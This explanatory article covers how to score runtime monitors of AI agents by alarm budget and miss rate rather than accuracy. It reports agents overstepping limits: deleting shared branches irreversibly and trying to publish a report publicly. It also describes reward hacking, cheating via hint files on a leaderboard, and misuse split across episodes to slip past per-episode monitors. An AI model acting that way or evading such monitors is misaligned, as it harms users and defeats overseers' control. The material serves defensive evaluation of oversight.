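# Scoring runtime monitors of AI agents by alarm budget and miss rate

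## What a runtime monitor does and why accuracy misjudges it

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools to run commands, edit files or send messages. It takes a step, reads the result and picks the next step, repeating this until it finishes the task or gives up. A runtime monitor is a separate program that reads the agent's behaviour as it works and raises an alarm when that behaviour looks suspect. People or other systems must then deal with the alarms. A monitor can be another language model, a small classifier that reads the numbers the agent computes internally, or a list of rules. Accuracy, the share of a monitor's verdicts that are right, is a poor measure of how good the monitor is because harmful behaviour is rare.

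### One episode, from first action to alarm

*How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the monitor inside the coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic. It includes a real incident that we use here to introduce terms. A user asked the agent to "clean up old branches", which are parallel copies of a code base that programmers have stopped using. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, built a pattern to match the old ones, and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and nobody could have undone the deletion.

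An episode is the whole run, from first command to last, and each command is an action. This was a harmful episode because it contained conduct that the overseer (whoever is responsible for the agent) wants caught. If the agent had merely misread the dates and stopped, leaving the task undone, it would have been a failed episode but not a harmful one. A failure can lead to harm. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Only the attempt to publish warranted an alarm. Many studies of monitors measure only failure, so their figures do not apply directly to harm.

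A monitor gives each action, or the episode so far, a suspicion score. Suppose the scores run from 0 to 1, and a monitor gives 0.02 to listing the branches, 0.15 to building the pattern and 0.93 to the deletion. The monitor raises an alarm when a score exceeds its threshold. At a threshold of 0.8, only the deletion raises an alarm. At 0.1, building the pattern does too, as do many innocent actions in other episodes. An alarm that arrives after the branches are gone counts as a miss if the overseer wanted to prevent the deletion.

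Claude Code's monitor is a language model that answers yes or no before an action runs. It reads the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot persuade the monitor to make a bad decision. A quick first stage errs on the side of blocking, and a slower second stage reasons about whatever the first one flagged.

An alarm may only create a log entry for someone to read later, or it may open a case for a review team. OpenAI has run a monitor over its internal coding agents, and the trade outlet IT Brief UK reported that the monitor covered tens of millions of episodes in five months. About 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, which went to safety and security staff, and many of those alerts came from deliberate tests. No conversation reached the highest severity.

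A monitor can also interrupt the agent. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes one that reads the entire run so far, pauses the session and alerts the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. Claude Code blocks only the flagged action and tells the agent why, and the agent usually finds another way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user to step in. If there is no user, it ends the process. A false alarm in this design normally leads to one retry, whereas halting the agent at every alarm would waste a lot of good work.

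### Counting the outcomes

When an episode is over, and somebody has established whether it was harmful, it belongs in one of four boxes. A harmful episode that raised an alarm is a true positive (TP), and a harmful episode that raised none is a false negative (FN), or miss. A benign episode that raised an alarm is a false positive (FP), or false alarm. A benign episode that passed quietly is a true negative (TN). With N for the total, the usual rates are:

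- Prevalence, *p* = (TP + FN) / N, the share of all episodes that are harmful.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of harmful episodes caught.
- Miss rate, *n* = FN / (TP + FN), which is 1 minus recall.
- False-alarm rate, *f* = FP / (FP + TN), the share of benign episodes flagged.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of alarms that point to a harmful episode.
- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / N, the share of all episodes the monitor got right.

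Miss rate is calculated over harmful episodes alone and false-alarm rate over benign ones alone, so neither changes just because harm becomes rarer. Precision and accuracy are calculated over a mix of both, so they change with how common harm is.

Anthropic reports its monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate per action. On 10,000 real tool calls, the full system blocked 0.4% of benign ones, and on 52 dangerous actions from real sessions, it let through 17%. With so few dangerous actions, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%. The quick first stage alone had a false-alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Each such pair of error rates is an operating point. A monitor with an adjustable threshold has one for each threshold, and a score should inform the choice among them.

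### A deployment in which silence scores best

In a hypothetical deployment, a company runs 10,000 episodes a day, each with 50 actions. Twenty of those episodes are harmful, a prevalence of 0.2%. The company's monitor has four threshold settings, from A (highest) to D (lowest). The table also includes a monitor that never raises an alarm.

| Setting | Benign episodes flagged | Harmful episodes missed | Caught per day | False alarms per day | Precision | Accuracy |
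|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never alarms | 0% | 100% | 0 | 0 | undefined | 99.8% |
| A | 0.1% | 60% | 8 | 10 | 44% | 99.78% |
| B | 1% | 30% | 14 | 100 | 12% | 98.9% |
| C | 5% | 15% | 17 | 499 | 3.3% | 95.0% |
| D | 39.5% | 4% | 19.2 | 3,942 | 0.5% | 60.6% |

In Setting B, the monitor raises false alarms on 1% of 9,980 benign episodes, or about 100, and misses 30% of 20 harmful episodes, or 6. That makes about 106 errors in 10,000 verdicts, an accuracy of 98.9%. The silent monitor misses all 20 harmful episodes but makes no other errors, so it ranks first on accuracy.

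Accuracy equals 1 − [*pn* + (1 − *p*)*f*], which is 1 − *p* for the silent monitor. Another monitor scores higher only when (1 − *p*)*f* is smaller than *p*(1 − *n*). It must therefore produce fewer false alarms than catches, which means its precision must exceed one half. Setting A falls just short, with 8 catches and 10 false alarms. Accuracy also gives a missed theft of credentials the same weight as one needless alarm. The time people spend reading alarms does matter, but hardly anyone thinks the two errors are equally bad.

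This problem is well known in machine learning. Google's developer guidance describes a model that always answers "no" when the class it should detect makes up 1% of the data. The model is 99% accurate "despite being useless", and Google advises against using accuracy for such imbalanced data. Accuracy is still a headline figure for agent monitors, however. *BraveGuard* (2026), which trains monitors to recognise unsafe episodes on computers, leads its results with a rise in average accuracy from 38.79% to 82.38%.

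Ranking monitors by accuracy can be misleading, as published results show. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested monitors on 1,220 tool calls from AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks that plant hostile instructions in the material an agent reads. It labelled single actions as safe or unsafe, so it measured harm rather than failure. Qwen3Guard, a model built to screen text for harmful content, was right on 70.57% of the calls but caught only 1.7% of the unsafe ones, or 6 of 352. GPT-4o, a general-purpose OpenAI model, caught all 352 but scored only 55.74%, because it also flagged about 540 of the 868 safe calls. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have scored 71.1%, higher than both. Neither model is an attractive product, but they have opposite faults, and accuracy alone does not show which fault a monitor has. High accuracy can still accompany a good catch rate. The monitor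 that Mou and colleagues trained themselves had the highest accuracy, 91.72%, and also caught 89% of the unsafe calls.

*StepGuard* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that unsafe executions are rare in the real world, and it too puts average accuracy first, alongside F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Across two sets of tool calls, Qwen3Guard averages 75.6% accuracy, compared with 60.8% for ShieldAgent, a monitor designed for agents. But on one of those sets Qwen3Guard's F1 is 0.0, which means it caught no unsafe calls.

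The mix of episodes in a test set can also change the ranking. On a test set in which half the episodes are harmful, settings A to D of the invented monitor have accuracies of about 70%, 84.5%, 90% and 78%. Setting A, the best of the four in deployment, is now the worst, although the monitor has not changed.

When most episodes in a test set are bad, accuracy instead favours a monitor that flags nearly everything. Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, studied failure rather than harm in simulated customer service, and 596 of their 660 test runs failed. They asked a language model whether each run had succeeded, and it called 99% of the runs failures. Calling nearly every run a failure would by itself give an accuracy of about 90%. Ranking the runs by the model's confidence did no better than chance at separating failures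 from successes.

### The base-rate problem

Precision measures how likely an alarm is to be correct, which accuracy does not. In the invented deployment, setting B flags only one benign episode in a hundred, yet about seven of its eight alarms are false.

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000; conference version 1999) is the classic statement of this problem for computer security. It starts with a medical test that is right 99% of the time, for sick and healthy people alike, and a disease that affects one person in 10,000. Someone who tests positive has only about a 1% chance of being ill, because the healthy people who test positive far outnumber the people who are ill. People commit the base-rate fallacy when they ignore how rare the disease is.

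Axelsson then imagines a small computer installation that writes a million audit records a day and suffers two intrusions that touch ten records each. The prevalence is 2 in 100,000. Even a detector that catches every intrusion needs a false-alarm rate near 1 in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. At 1 in 1,000, precision drops to about 2%. Axelsson concludes that the false-alarm rate limits such a system much more than the detection rate does. Axelsson also took studies of operators in power stations and factories to suggest that people stop trusting a device well before half its alarms are false, though nobody had yet tested this for intrusion detection.

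For agent monitors the same calculation is easiest in odds:

true alarms / false alarms = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − *n*) / *f*]

The first factor depends on the deployment and the second on the monitor. For setting B the factors are 20/9,980 and 0.70/0.01, and their product is 0.14, or 14 true alarms for every 100 false ones. Halving B's miss rate while holding its false-alarm rate at 1% would raise precision only from 12% to about 15%. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% while holding the miss rate at 30% would raise it to 58%. If harmful episodes fell from 20 a day to 2, precision would fall to about 1.4% even if the monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate stayed the same.

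In *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second*, Raghav (2026) had one agent press another, for up to 20 rounds, to reveal a secret the second had been told to keep. The monitor was a small classifier that read the second agent's internal state before each output. Raghav set its threshold to flag 5% of calls (single requests to the model) in control runs where nobody asked for the secret. On fresh test runs, the monitor caught 31 of 38 leaking calls, or 82%, but only 24% of the calls it flagged were real leaks. Leaks made up about 2% of the calls in that test. At the invented deployment's rate of 0.2%, the same error rates would give a precision of roughly 3%.

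Precision therefore can't replace accuracy as a measure of the monitor itself, because it depends partly on the deployment. It also doesn't measure misses, so a monitor that raised only one alarm a year would have perfect precision if that alarm was correct.

Some researchers already use other scores. *Agent Safety From Within* (2026), which detects harmful episodes from an agent's internal states, uses macro-F1, the average of the F1 for harmful episodes and the F1 for benign ones. The silent monitor loses its advantage under macro-F1, scoring about 0.50 against 0.71 for setting A. But F1 still shifts with prevalence because it includes precision, and it can also favor a monitor that flags everything. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) tests whether monitors can foresee unethical conduct from the steps that lead up to it, using 1,000 episodes in matched ethical and unethical pairs. One very small model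 scored an F1 of 0.667 in all five subject areas, exactly the score a monitor would get by flagging every episode, while a larger model from the same family averaged 0.510.

*Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) scores the detection of hazardous actions by Youden's J, which is recall minus false-alarm rate and does not depend directly on prevalence. Setting C scores higher on J than setting B, 0.80 to 0.69, but it raises 399 more false alarms a day for three more catches. J does not measure whether anyone has time to read the alarms.

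Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, builds that limit into the objective by choosing the threshold that catches the most while keeping the false-alarm rate within a fixed budget. But an overseer has to open an alarm before finding out that it is false, so the workload depends on all alarms, including true ones. That suggests scoring a monitor by the share of all activity it flags and the share of harmful episodes it misses, perhaps instead of by accuracy.

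## Choosing what to count: actions, time or whole episodes

A monitor can flag 1% of an agent's actions and 40% of its episodes on the same day at the same threshold, so "the share of activity flagged" means little without a unit. An evaluator also has to decide what counts as one miss, whether alarms close together count as one or several, how long an alarm lasts, and how early or late it can come and still count as a catch. These choices can change a score more than replacing the monitor would.

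Fraud investigators faced this problem in the 1990s. Fawcett and Provost (1999), in *Activity Monitoring*, named the general task of watching many customers, machines or news feeds for events that call for action. Provost (2001), in a talk also titled *Activity Monitoring*, showed the phone records of one defrauded customer in Brooklyn. Five of the twelve calls in eleven days were fraudulent, and those five all lasted under 40 seconds and were made from the Boston area. A detector could score each call, but the phone company wanted to know which accounts were compromised, because it could take corrective action on an account. Provost also noted that a second alarm on an account is less valuable than the first, because it adds little new information.

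An agent's actions correspond to the calls, and its episodes to the accounts. The best unit to count is usually the one the overseer acts on. If the monitor blocks a single command and lets the agent carry on, as Claude Code's does, every flagged action interrupts the agent. If a reviewer reads the whole transcript after an alarm, there is one review per episode, however many actions the monitor flagged.

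### From actions to episodes

Setting D of the invented deployment shows how far apart the two counts can be. At that setting the monitor wrongly flags 1% of benign actions. Suppose its errors are independent, so that a false alarm on one action makes a false alarm on the next no more likely. A benign episode of 50 actions then passes quietly only if all 50 do:

share of benign episodes flagged = 1 − 0.99^50 = 39.5%

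A harmful episode in this deployment has three harmful actions and 47 benign ones, and the monitor catches each harmful action 60% of the time. It misses the episode only if it misses all three and also raises no false alarm on the other 47:

share of harmful episodes missed = 0.4^3 × 0.99^47 = 4.0%

The monitor has a false-alarm rate of 1% and a miss rate of 40% when counted by action, but 39.5% and 4% when counted by episode. Both pairs are valid, but they give very different impressions of the monitor. Anthropic's monitor blocked 0.4% of benign tool calls, which on the same assumptions would mean false alarms in about 18% of 50-action episodes.

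Independence is a strong assumption, and real false alarms probably cluster. An agent reconfiguring a server issues many commands that look dangerous, while one summarising a report issues hardly any. Suppose a tenth of benign episodes involve server reconfiguration, and the monitor flags 9.1% of the actions in them but only 0.1% elsewhere. The average is still 1% of actions, but only 14% of benign episodes raise an alarm. If the monitor flagged every action in one benign episode out of a hundred and nothing in the rest, the false alarm rate would be 1% for both actions and episodes.

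Bunching reduces the number of episodes to review, but when it affects harmful actions, more harmful episodes are missed. If the three harmful actions are steps in one disguised plan, the monitor may flag either all of them or none. Its 60% catch rate then applies to the whole plan, and the share of harmful episodes missed rises from 4% to 25%. The share rises to about 40% if the false alarms bunch too, because fewer harmful episodes are then flagged by accident. All of these monitors have the same error rates per action, so episode rates can't be calculated from action rates alone, and an evaluator who wants them has to count episodes.

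### Catching long episodes by luck

When both axes count the same thing, a monitor that flags a share τ at random misses 1 − τ, which is the diagonal of the Molchan diagram. That baseline doesn't apply when one axis shows the share of *actions* flagged, which can be read directly from a log, and the other shows the share of *episodes* missed, which is what the overseer cares about. Setting D flags 1% of actions and misses 4% of harmful episodes. Comparing it with the diagonal would wrongly suggest that a random monitor misses 99% of harmful episodes and that D catches almost a hundred times as many as chance.

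That comparison is wrong. A monitor that flags 1% of actions at random gets fifty tries at each 50-action episode, so it misses only 0.99^50, or 60.5%, of them. For episodes of L actions the chance line is

share of episodes missed by chance = (1 − τ)^L

where τ is the share of actions flagged. Setting D catches 96% of harmful episodes where random flagging would catch 39.5%, which makes it about 2.4 times as good as chance.

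The chance line falls quickly as episodes get longer. Randomly flagging 1% of actions misses 90% of 10-action episodes, 13% of 200-action episodes and fewer than 1% of 500-action episodes. If a company gives its agents longer tasks, its miss rate at a fixed share of flagged actions will fall even if the monitor doesn't change. Because harmful episodes differ in length, the evaluator should average (1 − τ)^L over the actual lengths. If half of them have 10 actions and half have 200, randomly flagging 1% of actions misses 52% of episodes, but using the average length of 105 in the formula would give 35%.

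A wrong chance line can also make weak evidence look overwhelming. Researchers who try to predict epileptic seizures have a standard test for whether a predictor does better than luck, and *Scale Invariance Properties of Intracerebral EEG Improve Seizure Prediction* sets it out. If a chance predictor catches each seizure with probability ρ, the probability that it catches at least *n* of *N* is

P = 1 − Σ C(*N*, *k*) ρ^*k* (1 − ρ)^(*N* − *k*), summed over *k* from 0 to *n* − 1

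Suppose an agent monitor flags 1% of actions and catches six of eight harmful 50-action episodes. The correct ρ is 39.5%, the chance that flagging 1% of actions at random hits at least one of the 50 actions in an episode. At that rate, a random monitor would catch at least six of the eight episodes about once in 21 tries. Setting ρ to 1% would wrongly put the odds at about one in 36 billion.

### How early or late an alarm may come

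So far any alarm in a harmful episode has counted as a catch, even one on a harmless command long before the harm, but an evaluator can be stricter. In the table below, the harmful actions are the 20th, 30th and 40th of 50, and the monitor still runs at setting D with independent errors.

| An alarm counts as a catch if it falls | Setting D misses | Random flagging of 1% of actions misses |
|---|---|---|
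| anywhere in the episode | 4.0% | 60.5% |
| on any of the three harmful actions | 6.4% | 97.0% |
| on or before the first harmful action | 33% | 82% |
| on the first harmful action itself | 40% | 99% |

The stretch in which an alarm earns credit is its credit window. In general the exponent in the chance line is the number of actions in that window, and L is right only when the whole episode qualifies. An overseer who investigates after the fact can use the first row. One who wants to stop the first harmful act needs the third or fourth, and there the miss rate is eight to ten times as high. The third row is a little generous, since some of its catches are false alarms on earlier, innocent actions, and a reviewer who opened the episode at that point might find nothing wrong and let the agent go on. (Whether an alarm in good time does any good is a further question.)

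Seizure prediction researchers have dealt with early alarms by defining two periods. *Automated algorithms for seizure forecast*, a systematic review, describes a prediction horizon, during which the seizure should not yet happen, followed by an occurrence period, in which it should begin. The horizon gives the patient time to take a fast-acting drug or get somewhere safe, so an alarm that comes too late to allow this gets no credit.

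The stricter window changes what luck can achieve here too. *Patient Specific Seizure Prediction System Using Hilbert Spectrum and Bayesian Networks Classifiers* gives a formula for a predictor that raises alarms at random moments. With *h* for the horizon, *o* for the occurrence period and ρ for the share of time spent in warning, it simplifies to

share caught by chance = 1 − (1 − ρ) × exp(1 − e^(−λ*h*)), where λ = −ln(1 − ρ) / (*h* + *o*)

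With no horizon, a chance predictor catches exactly a fraction ρ of events, where ρ is the fraction of time that warnings are on. If warnings are on 30% of the time, with a 10-minute horizon and a 50-minute occurrence period, it catches about 26% of events.

Late alarms are also hard to score, because nobody can say to the second when a seizure starts. Dan, Pale and colleagues (2024) propose a standard, *SzCORE*, for scoring programs that detect seizures from brain recordings. It allows an alarm up to 30 seconds before the marked start or 60 seconds after the marked end. They call their settings "somewhat arbitrary if pragmatic" and suggest that users adapt them, since an alarm meant to summon help needs tighter timing than a tool for reviewing old recordings. The start of harm in an agent episode is just as hard to mark. In the deleted-branches incident, one annotator might date the harm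 from the delete command and another from the moment the agent built its pattern without asking which copies the user meant.

A tolerance wide enough to absorb that disagreement can also count alarms as detections when they come too late to be useful. *RobustSeiz* (2026) uses the SzCORE tolerances but points out that doctors treat a five-minute convulsive seizure as an emergency, so a late alarm can leave no time for treatment and still count as a detection. It reports delay separately, giving the share of seizures detected early and the median lag. For agents, the equivalent is the number of actions between the first harmful action and the alarm. Activity monitoring has its own curve for this, the activity monitoring operating characteristic (AMOC). Unlike an ROC curve, it takes time to detection into account, according to the documentation of Temporian, a software library for time-stamped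 data.

A monitor's score also depends on which harms the evaluator counts. *Online Prediction of Lead Seizures from iEEG Data* tested a predictor on dogs and counted only "lead" seizures, those that follow a seizure-free period. According to the paper, studies that require a shorter seizure-free period usually report better scores, because follow-on seizures are much easier to predict. Counting every harmful action separately could inflate a monitor's score in the same way. Once an agent has started to copy credentials, the next twenty copies may be easy to spot, so a monitor could miss the first copy, the one that mattered, and still score well. Counting one catch or one miss per episode avoids this.

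### Counting alarms or counting time

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests software that finds activities in security-camera video, such as a person opening a car boot. *TRECVID 2020* (2021), an account of one round of tests, explains that nobody can count the non-events in a continuous video, so a false-alarm rate has no natural denominator, a problem that agent logs mostly avoid. NIST has used two measures instead. One is the number of false alarms per minute of video. The other is the share of activity-free time during which the software reports the activity. The first assumes that a reviewer's effort grows with the number of alarms, and the second that it grows with the length of video to watch.

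NIST has switched back and forth between counting false alarms per minute and measuring the share of time they take up. In 2018 it scored misses at 0.15 false alarms per minute and at 1 per minute. In 2019 and 2020 it averaged the miss rate over a range of time-based false-alarm rates. *Argus++* (2022), which describes a system scored this way, gives the upper end of that range as 20% of the time. *An overview on the evaluated video retrieval tasks at TRECVID 2022* (2023) reports that by the 2022 round the main score was misses at 0.1 false alarms per minute. NIST's *TREC'24 ActEV Self-Reported Leaderboard (SRL) Challenge* (2024) kept that score. An agent's actions and episodes are easy to count, so its evaluators have less need to use time instead, except perhaps for an agent that runs for weeks with no clear end to any task.

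NIST's *TRECVID ActEV 2021 Evaluation Plan* requires an alarm to overlap a real event by at least one second, or by half the event if the event is shorter than a second. Each alarm can match only one event, because otherwise a single alarm as long as the video would catch everything. The plan measures false alarms by duration, and where two overlap, the shared time counts twice. A false alarm that flickers on and off adds only the time it is on, whereas a count of alarms would include every flicker.

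Merging rules deal with the flicker. Dan and colleagues join alarms less than 90 seconds apart and split any alarm longer than five minutes. *EEGAgentBench* (2026), which tests language-model agents on brain recordings, follows these rules and lets one alarm match several seizures. An alarm that stays on all day gains nothing from this, because it is split into five-minute pieces and most of them would be false alarms. *Weak self-supervised learning for seizure forecasting* treats all false alarms within an hour as one, so a program with sixty false alarms an hour gets the same count as a program with one. The study also reports the share of time each patient spends in warning, which partly guards against this problem.

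How much merging reduces the number of alarms for agents depends on how the alarms are spread across episodes. Setting D raises about 5,000 alarms on single actions each day. If they are independent, they fall in about 4,000 episodes, so merging by episode removes a fifth of them. If they cluster as in the server example, the false alarms fall in about 1,400 episodes, and merging removes more than two thirds of them.

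Time in warning is the nearest precedent for the alarm fraction, because it covers all warnings, true and false. NIST's two measures cover only false ones, so they describe a false-alarm budget. *Epileptic seizure forecasting with wearable‐based nocturnal sleep features* reports time in warning beside sensitivity, the medical word for recall. With forecasts 24 hours ahead, the method beat chance for 18 of 45 patients. In those 18, it caught 64% of seizures on average with warnings on for 30% of the time, which is 34 points above chance. Across all 45, it caught 28% on average with warnings on for 22% of the time, a difference of 6 points. The study reports an average gain of 13.7 points for the whole group, after setting every negative result to zero.

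Seconds are a doubtful unit for agents, however, because an agent that waits ten minutes for a test suite gives the reviewer nothing more to read. The number of actions or the length of the transcript is probably a better measure of the reviewer's workload.

### When the monitor keeps its own clock

Some monitors keep a running score that rises with each sign of trouble and fades over time, and they raise an alarm for as long as the score is above a threshold. *Bistable by Construction* (Modgil, 2026) tested how such a monitor behaves when the agent's pace changes. It used 20 recorded runs, each of 25 to 59 actions, in which a coding agent tried to fix real software bugs. The monitor tracked a simulated "frustration" level, so the study measured signs of difficulty, not harm or whether the run failed. The score lost half its excess every 150 seconds, and the alarm was on whenever the score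 was 0.7 or higher. Modgil replayed the runs with different gaps between actions and compared this alarm with one that sounds only when the score rises past 0.7 and can sound again only after the score has dropped below 0.5.

| Gap between actions | Runs that ever reach the threshold | Median alarms per run, counting every action above it | Median alarms per run, counting only upward crossings |
|---|---|---|---|
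| 0 or 1 second | 20 of 20 | 18 | 1 |
| 5 seconds | 19 | 16 | 1 |
| 15 seconds | 14 | 4 | 1 |
| 30 seconds | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 60 seconds | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 150 seconds or more | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With gaps of a second or less, the alarm came on and almost never turned off. With gaps of about 60 seconds or more, it was almost always silent. In every run, the change happened at a gap between 1 and 30 seconds, and the agent's behaviour was the same throughout.

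Modgil's second, simpler monitor shows why. It adds 0.15 to its score for each action that ends in an error, and the score fades at the same rate as the first monitor's. With one second between actions, the score loses about 0.5% between one action and the next, so errors add up. With 60 seconds it loses 24%, and even an agent that made an error at every step would level off at about 0.62, below the threshold. A third monitor counted steps instead of seconds. It added 1 for each error, subtracted 0.1 for each action and raised an alarm when the score reached 1. Its alarms were the same at every gap between actions.

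How often real agents fall into the constant-alarm range is less certain. Modgil timed five live runs of a small, fast model and found a median gap of 1.5 seconds between actions, well inside that range. A correction to the paper narrows that claim because production agents with stronger models acted more slowly, and in their shorter sessions the monitor gathered too little evidence to raise an alarm.

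An alarm fraction measured by replaying logs at full speed may therefore be no guide to the deployed monitor's alarm fraction if the monitor's score fades with elapsed time. Modgil found this effect after discovering that an earlier study had replayed its runs with no time between actions. The evaluator can replay the logs with their original timing or choose a monitor that counts steps instead of time. The length of an alarm also matters a lot. In the last two columns of the table, the same threshold crossing at a one-second gap counts as one alarm or eighteen, depending on that length.

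### Harm spread over several episodes

Even a whole episode can be too small a unit. Stein, Brown and colleagues, in *Detecting Safety Violations Across Many Agent Traces*, give the example of a person who asks for a script that encrypts files and saves the key, and in a separate conversation asks for a web page that demands a bitcoin to unlock the files. Either request might be innocent alone, but together they produce ransomware. If annotators label each episode by itself, they may mark both as benign, and a monitor that flags neither will have a measured miss rate of zero despite missing the attack.

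Stein and colleagues studied harm of this sort by hiding the six episodes of one misuse campaign in a collection of about 120 or 600 episodes, the rest of them benign. They compared a monitor that reads one episode at a time with their system, Meerkat, which groups similar episodes and has an agent search the groups for episodes that together amount to a violation. They scored both by average precision, which is precision averaged over levels of recall. In the larger collections, a random ranking would score about 0.01, since about 1% of the episodes belong to the campaign. On biological misuse at that size, the single-episode monitor scored near zero, while Meerkat with one of its underlying models scored 0.142, about fourteen times the score of a random ranking. A reviewer working down Meerkat's ranking would still open mostly benign episodes.

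Meerkat's search is also erratic. When a large collection contained one campaign of computer misuse, Meerkat ranked the episodes better than chance in one run out of ten at its lowest reasoning effort and in five out of ten at its highest. When the evidence was in a single episode, as when an agent cheats on a coding test, the single-episode monitor was fairly strong and Meerkat's advantage was smaller.

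When harm is spread across a campaign of six harmless-looking episodes, misses are counted by campaign but alarms are still counted by episode, so the mixed-unit problem returns. Flagging 10% of episodes at random hits at least one of the six in 47% of campaigns, but a reviewer who opens a single harmless-looking episode learns nothing from it. Random flagging hits two or more of the six in only 11% of campaigns, and even then somebody has to read them side by side. A fair rule would give credit only when the alarm brings together enough of the episodes to show the harm.

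Sometimes the natural unit to count is larger than an episode. Stein and colleagues ran Meerkat over 364 episodes from the top entry on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a public test of agents that work at a command line. They found that the developers' software had given the agent files of hints, which contained the exact answers to two tasks. When they replaced the results of runs that referred to those files with results from the next-best entry using the same model, the pass rate fell from 81.8% to 71.7% and the entry dropped to 14th place. A leaderboard's operator would act on the whole entry, so an auditor who overlooked the files would have missed one cheating entry, however many episodes had used them.

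## Drawing ROC and precision–recall curves, and what they hide

With whole episodes as the unit, each threshold of the invented monitor gives one false-alarm rate and one recall. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots recall against false-alarm rate for all thresholds, with false-alarm rate on the horizontal axis. The curve starts in the bottom-left corner, where the threshold is above every score and the monitor flags nothing. As the threshold falls, the curve passes through A (0.1%, 40%), B (1%, 70%), C (5%, 85%) and D (39.5%, 96%), and it ends in the top-right corner, where the monitor flags everything. The curve for a monitor that flags at random follows the diagonal between those corners, and the curve for a good monitor bows towards the top left.

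### The area as a ranking test

The area under the ROC curve (AUROC) reduces the curve to one number, which is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for random flagging. Joining the invented monitor's points with straight lines gives an area of 0.94.

This area is also the probability that a randomly chosen harmful episode scores higher than a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting as half. As the threshold drops past the day's episodes one at a time, each of the 20 harmful episodes raises the curve by one twentieth. This adds a horizontal strip of area that runs from the current false-alarm rate to the right-hand edge. The strip's length is the share of benign episodes that score lower than that harmful episode. The total area is therefore the average share of benign episodes that a harmful episode outscores.

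ROC curves are useful partly because neither axis depends on prevalence. A test set in which half the episodes are harmful should give the same curve as a deployment in which 0.2% are, provided the episodes are otherwise alike. Accuracy, by contrast, ranked settings A to D in different orders on those two mixes. ROC curves also compare monitors without a chosen threshold, which helps when one monitor gives ratings out of ten and another gives probabilities. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested six language models as detectors of reward hacking, in which a model games the test or score it is judged by without doing the task. Reward hacking counts here as harm, not mere failure, because an overseer wants to catch it. At a common threshold of 0.5, GPT-5 Nano flagged 35.3% of benign responses and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite flagged 2.2%. Much of that difference could come from GPT-5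 Nano giving higher scores to everything, which a different threshold would correct. But GPT-5 Nano also had a lower AUROC (0.817 against 0.960), which indicates that it is worse at ranking reward hacks above benign responses, and changing the threshold can't improve the ranking.

Comparing AUROCs from different test sets is riskier, because the area depends on how hard the benign episodes are to tell from the harmful ones. An agent's score can exceed its real progress because it cheated or because it made honest mistakes, and *Hacking or Just Failing?* (Kezendirane, 2026) tests whether monitors can tell the two apart. A small agent reconciling delivery records could raise its visible score by dropping unfinished orders from the list or marking them complete. Of 60 episodes, 14 contained an attempt to cheat and 35 were honest failures, 29 of them with a score above the true progress. Kezendirane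 computed the area from the 14 attempts and those 29 failures only. The small Llama 3.1 8B scored 0.64, and the more capable Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.80. Benign episodes whose score matched the true progress would probably have been easier to dismiss. With only 14 attempts, the 95% interval for Gemini runs from 0.66 to 0.93, so the test is stronger evidence that Gemini did better than of how large the difference is.

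### Most of the area is out of reach

In the hypothetical deployment, a false-alarm rate of 5% means 499 needless reviews a day. About 96% of the area under the ROC curve lies to the right of that point, and only about 0.5% lies to the left of setting B.

The ranking interpretation of AUROC leads to the same problem. An AUROC of 0.94 means that a harmful episode scores below 6% of benign ones on average, which is almost 600 of the 9,980 benign episodes. The median harmful episode has only about 40 benign episodes above it. A few very badly ranked harmful episodes raise the average, and no threshold within the alarm budget would catch them anyway.

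An evaluator who selects monitors by AUROC can therefore reward the wrong improvement. Suppose one update raises the scores of the 4% of harmful episodes that even setting D misses, just enough for D to catch them. AUROC rises by 0.019, but recall at a 1% or 5% false-alarm rate doesn't change. If another update only raises recall at a 1% false-alarm rate from 70% to 80%, the monitor catches two more harmful episodes a day, but AUROC rises by just 0.002.

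Two monitors with the same AUROC can also differ greatly at the thresholds that matter. The table compares the invented monitor with a second invented one that has the same AUROC, 0.94.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | First monitor's recall | Second monitor's recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 70% | 30% |
| 5% | 499 | 85% | 70% |
| 20% | 1,996 | 90% | 98% |

A company that can review about a hundred episodes a day would catch 14 harmful ones with the first monitor and 6 with the second. The second monitor does better only at about 2,000 false alarms a day.

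Real monitors can also rank differently by area under the curve than at a fixed false-alarm rate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (Belenky, Itria and Johns, 2026) compared a small network, trained on a laptop to recognise reward hacking in recorded runs, with GPT-5.4 acting as a judge. On the paper's cleaned test set, the judge had a slightly larger area, 0.951 to 0.947, but at a 5% false-alarm rate it caught 71% of the hacks while the network caught 83%. The network had trained on other runs from the same collection and the judge had not, so the network may lose its advantage on unfamiliar agents. The judge's originally published figure of 62% would make the gap larger, but it comes from a different set of runs.

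Kezendirane's results contain a smaller example. With one prompt, Gemini had an AUROC of 0.84 and caught 6 of the 14 attempts. With another, it had a lower AUROC of 0.80 but caught 9. At the same threshold, it raised one false alarm among the 35 honest failures with each prompt.

### Recall at a fixed false-alarm rate

The simplest fix is to choose a false-alarm rate that the overseer can handle and report recall at that rate. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the two invented monitors have recalls of 70% and 30%.

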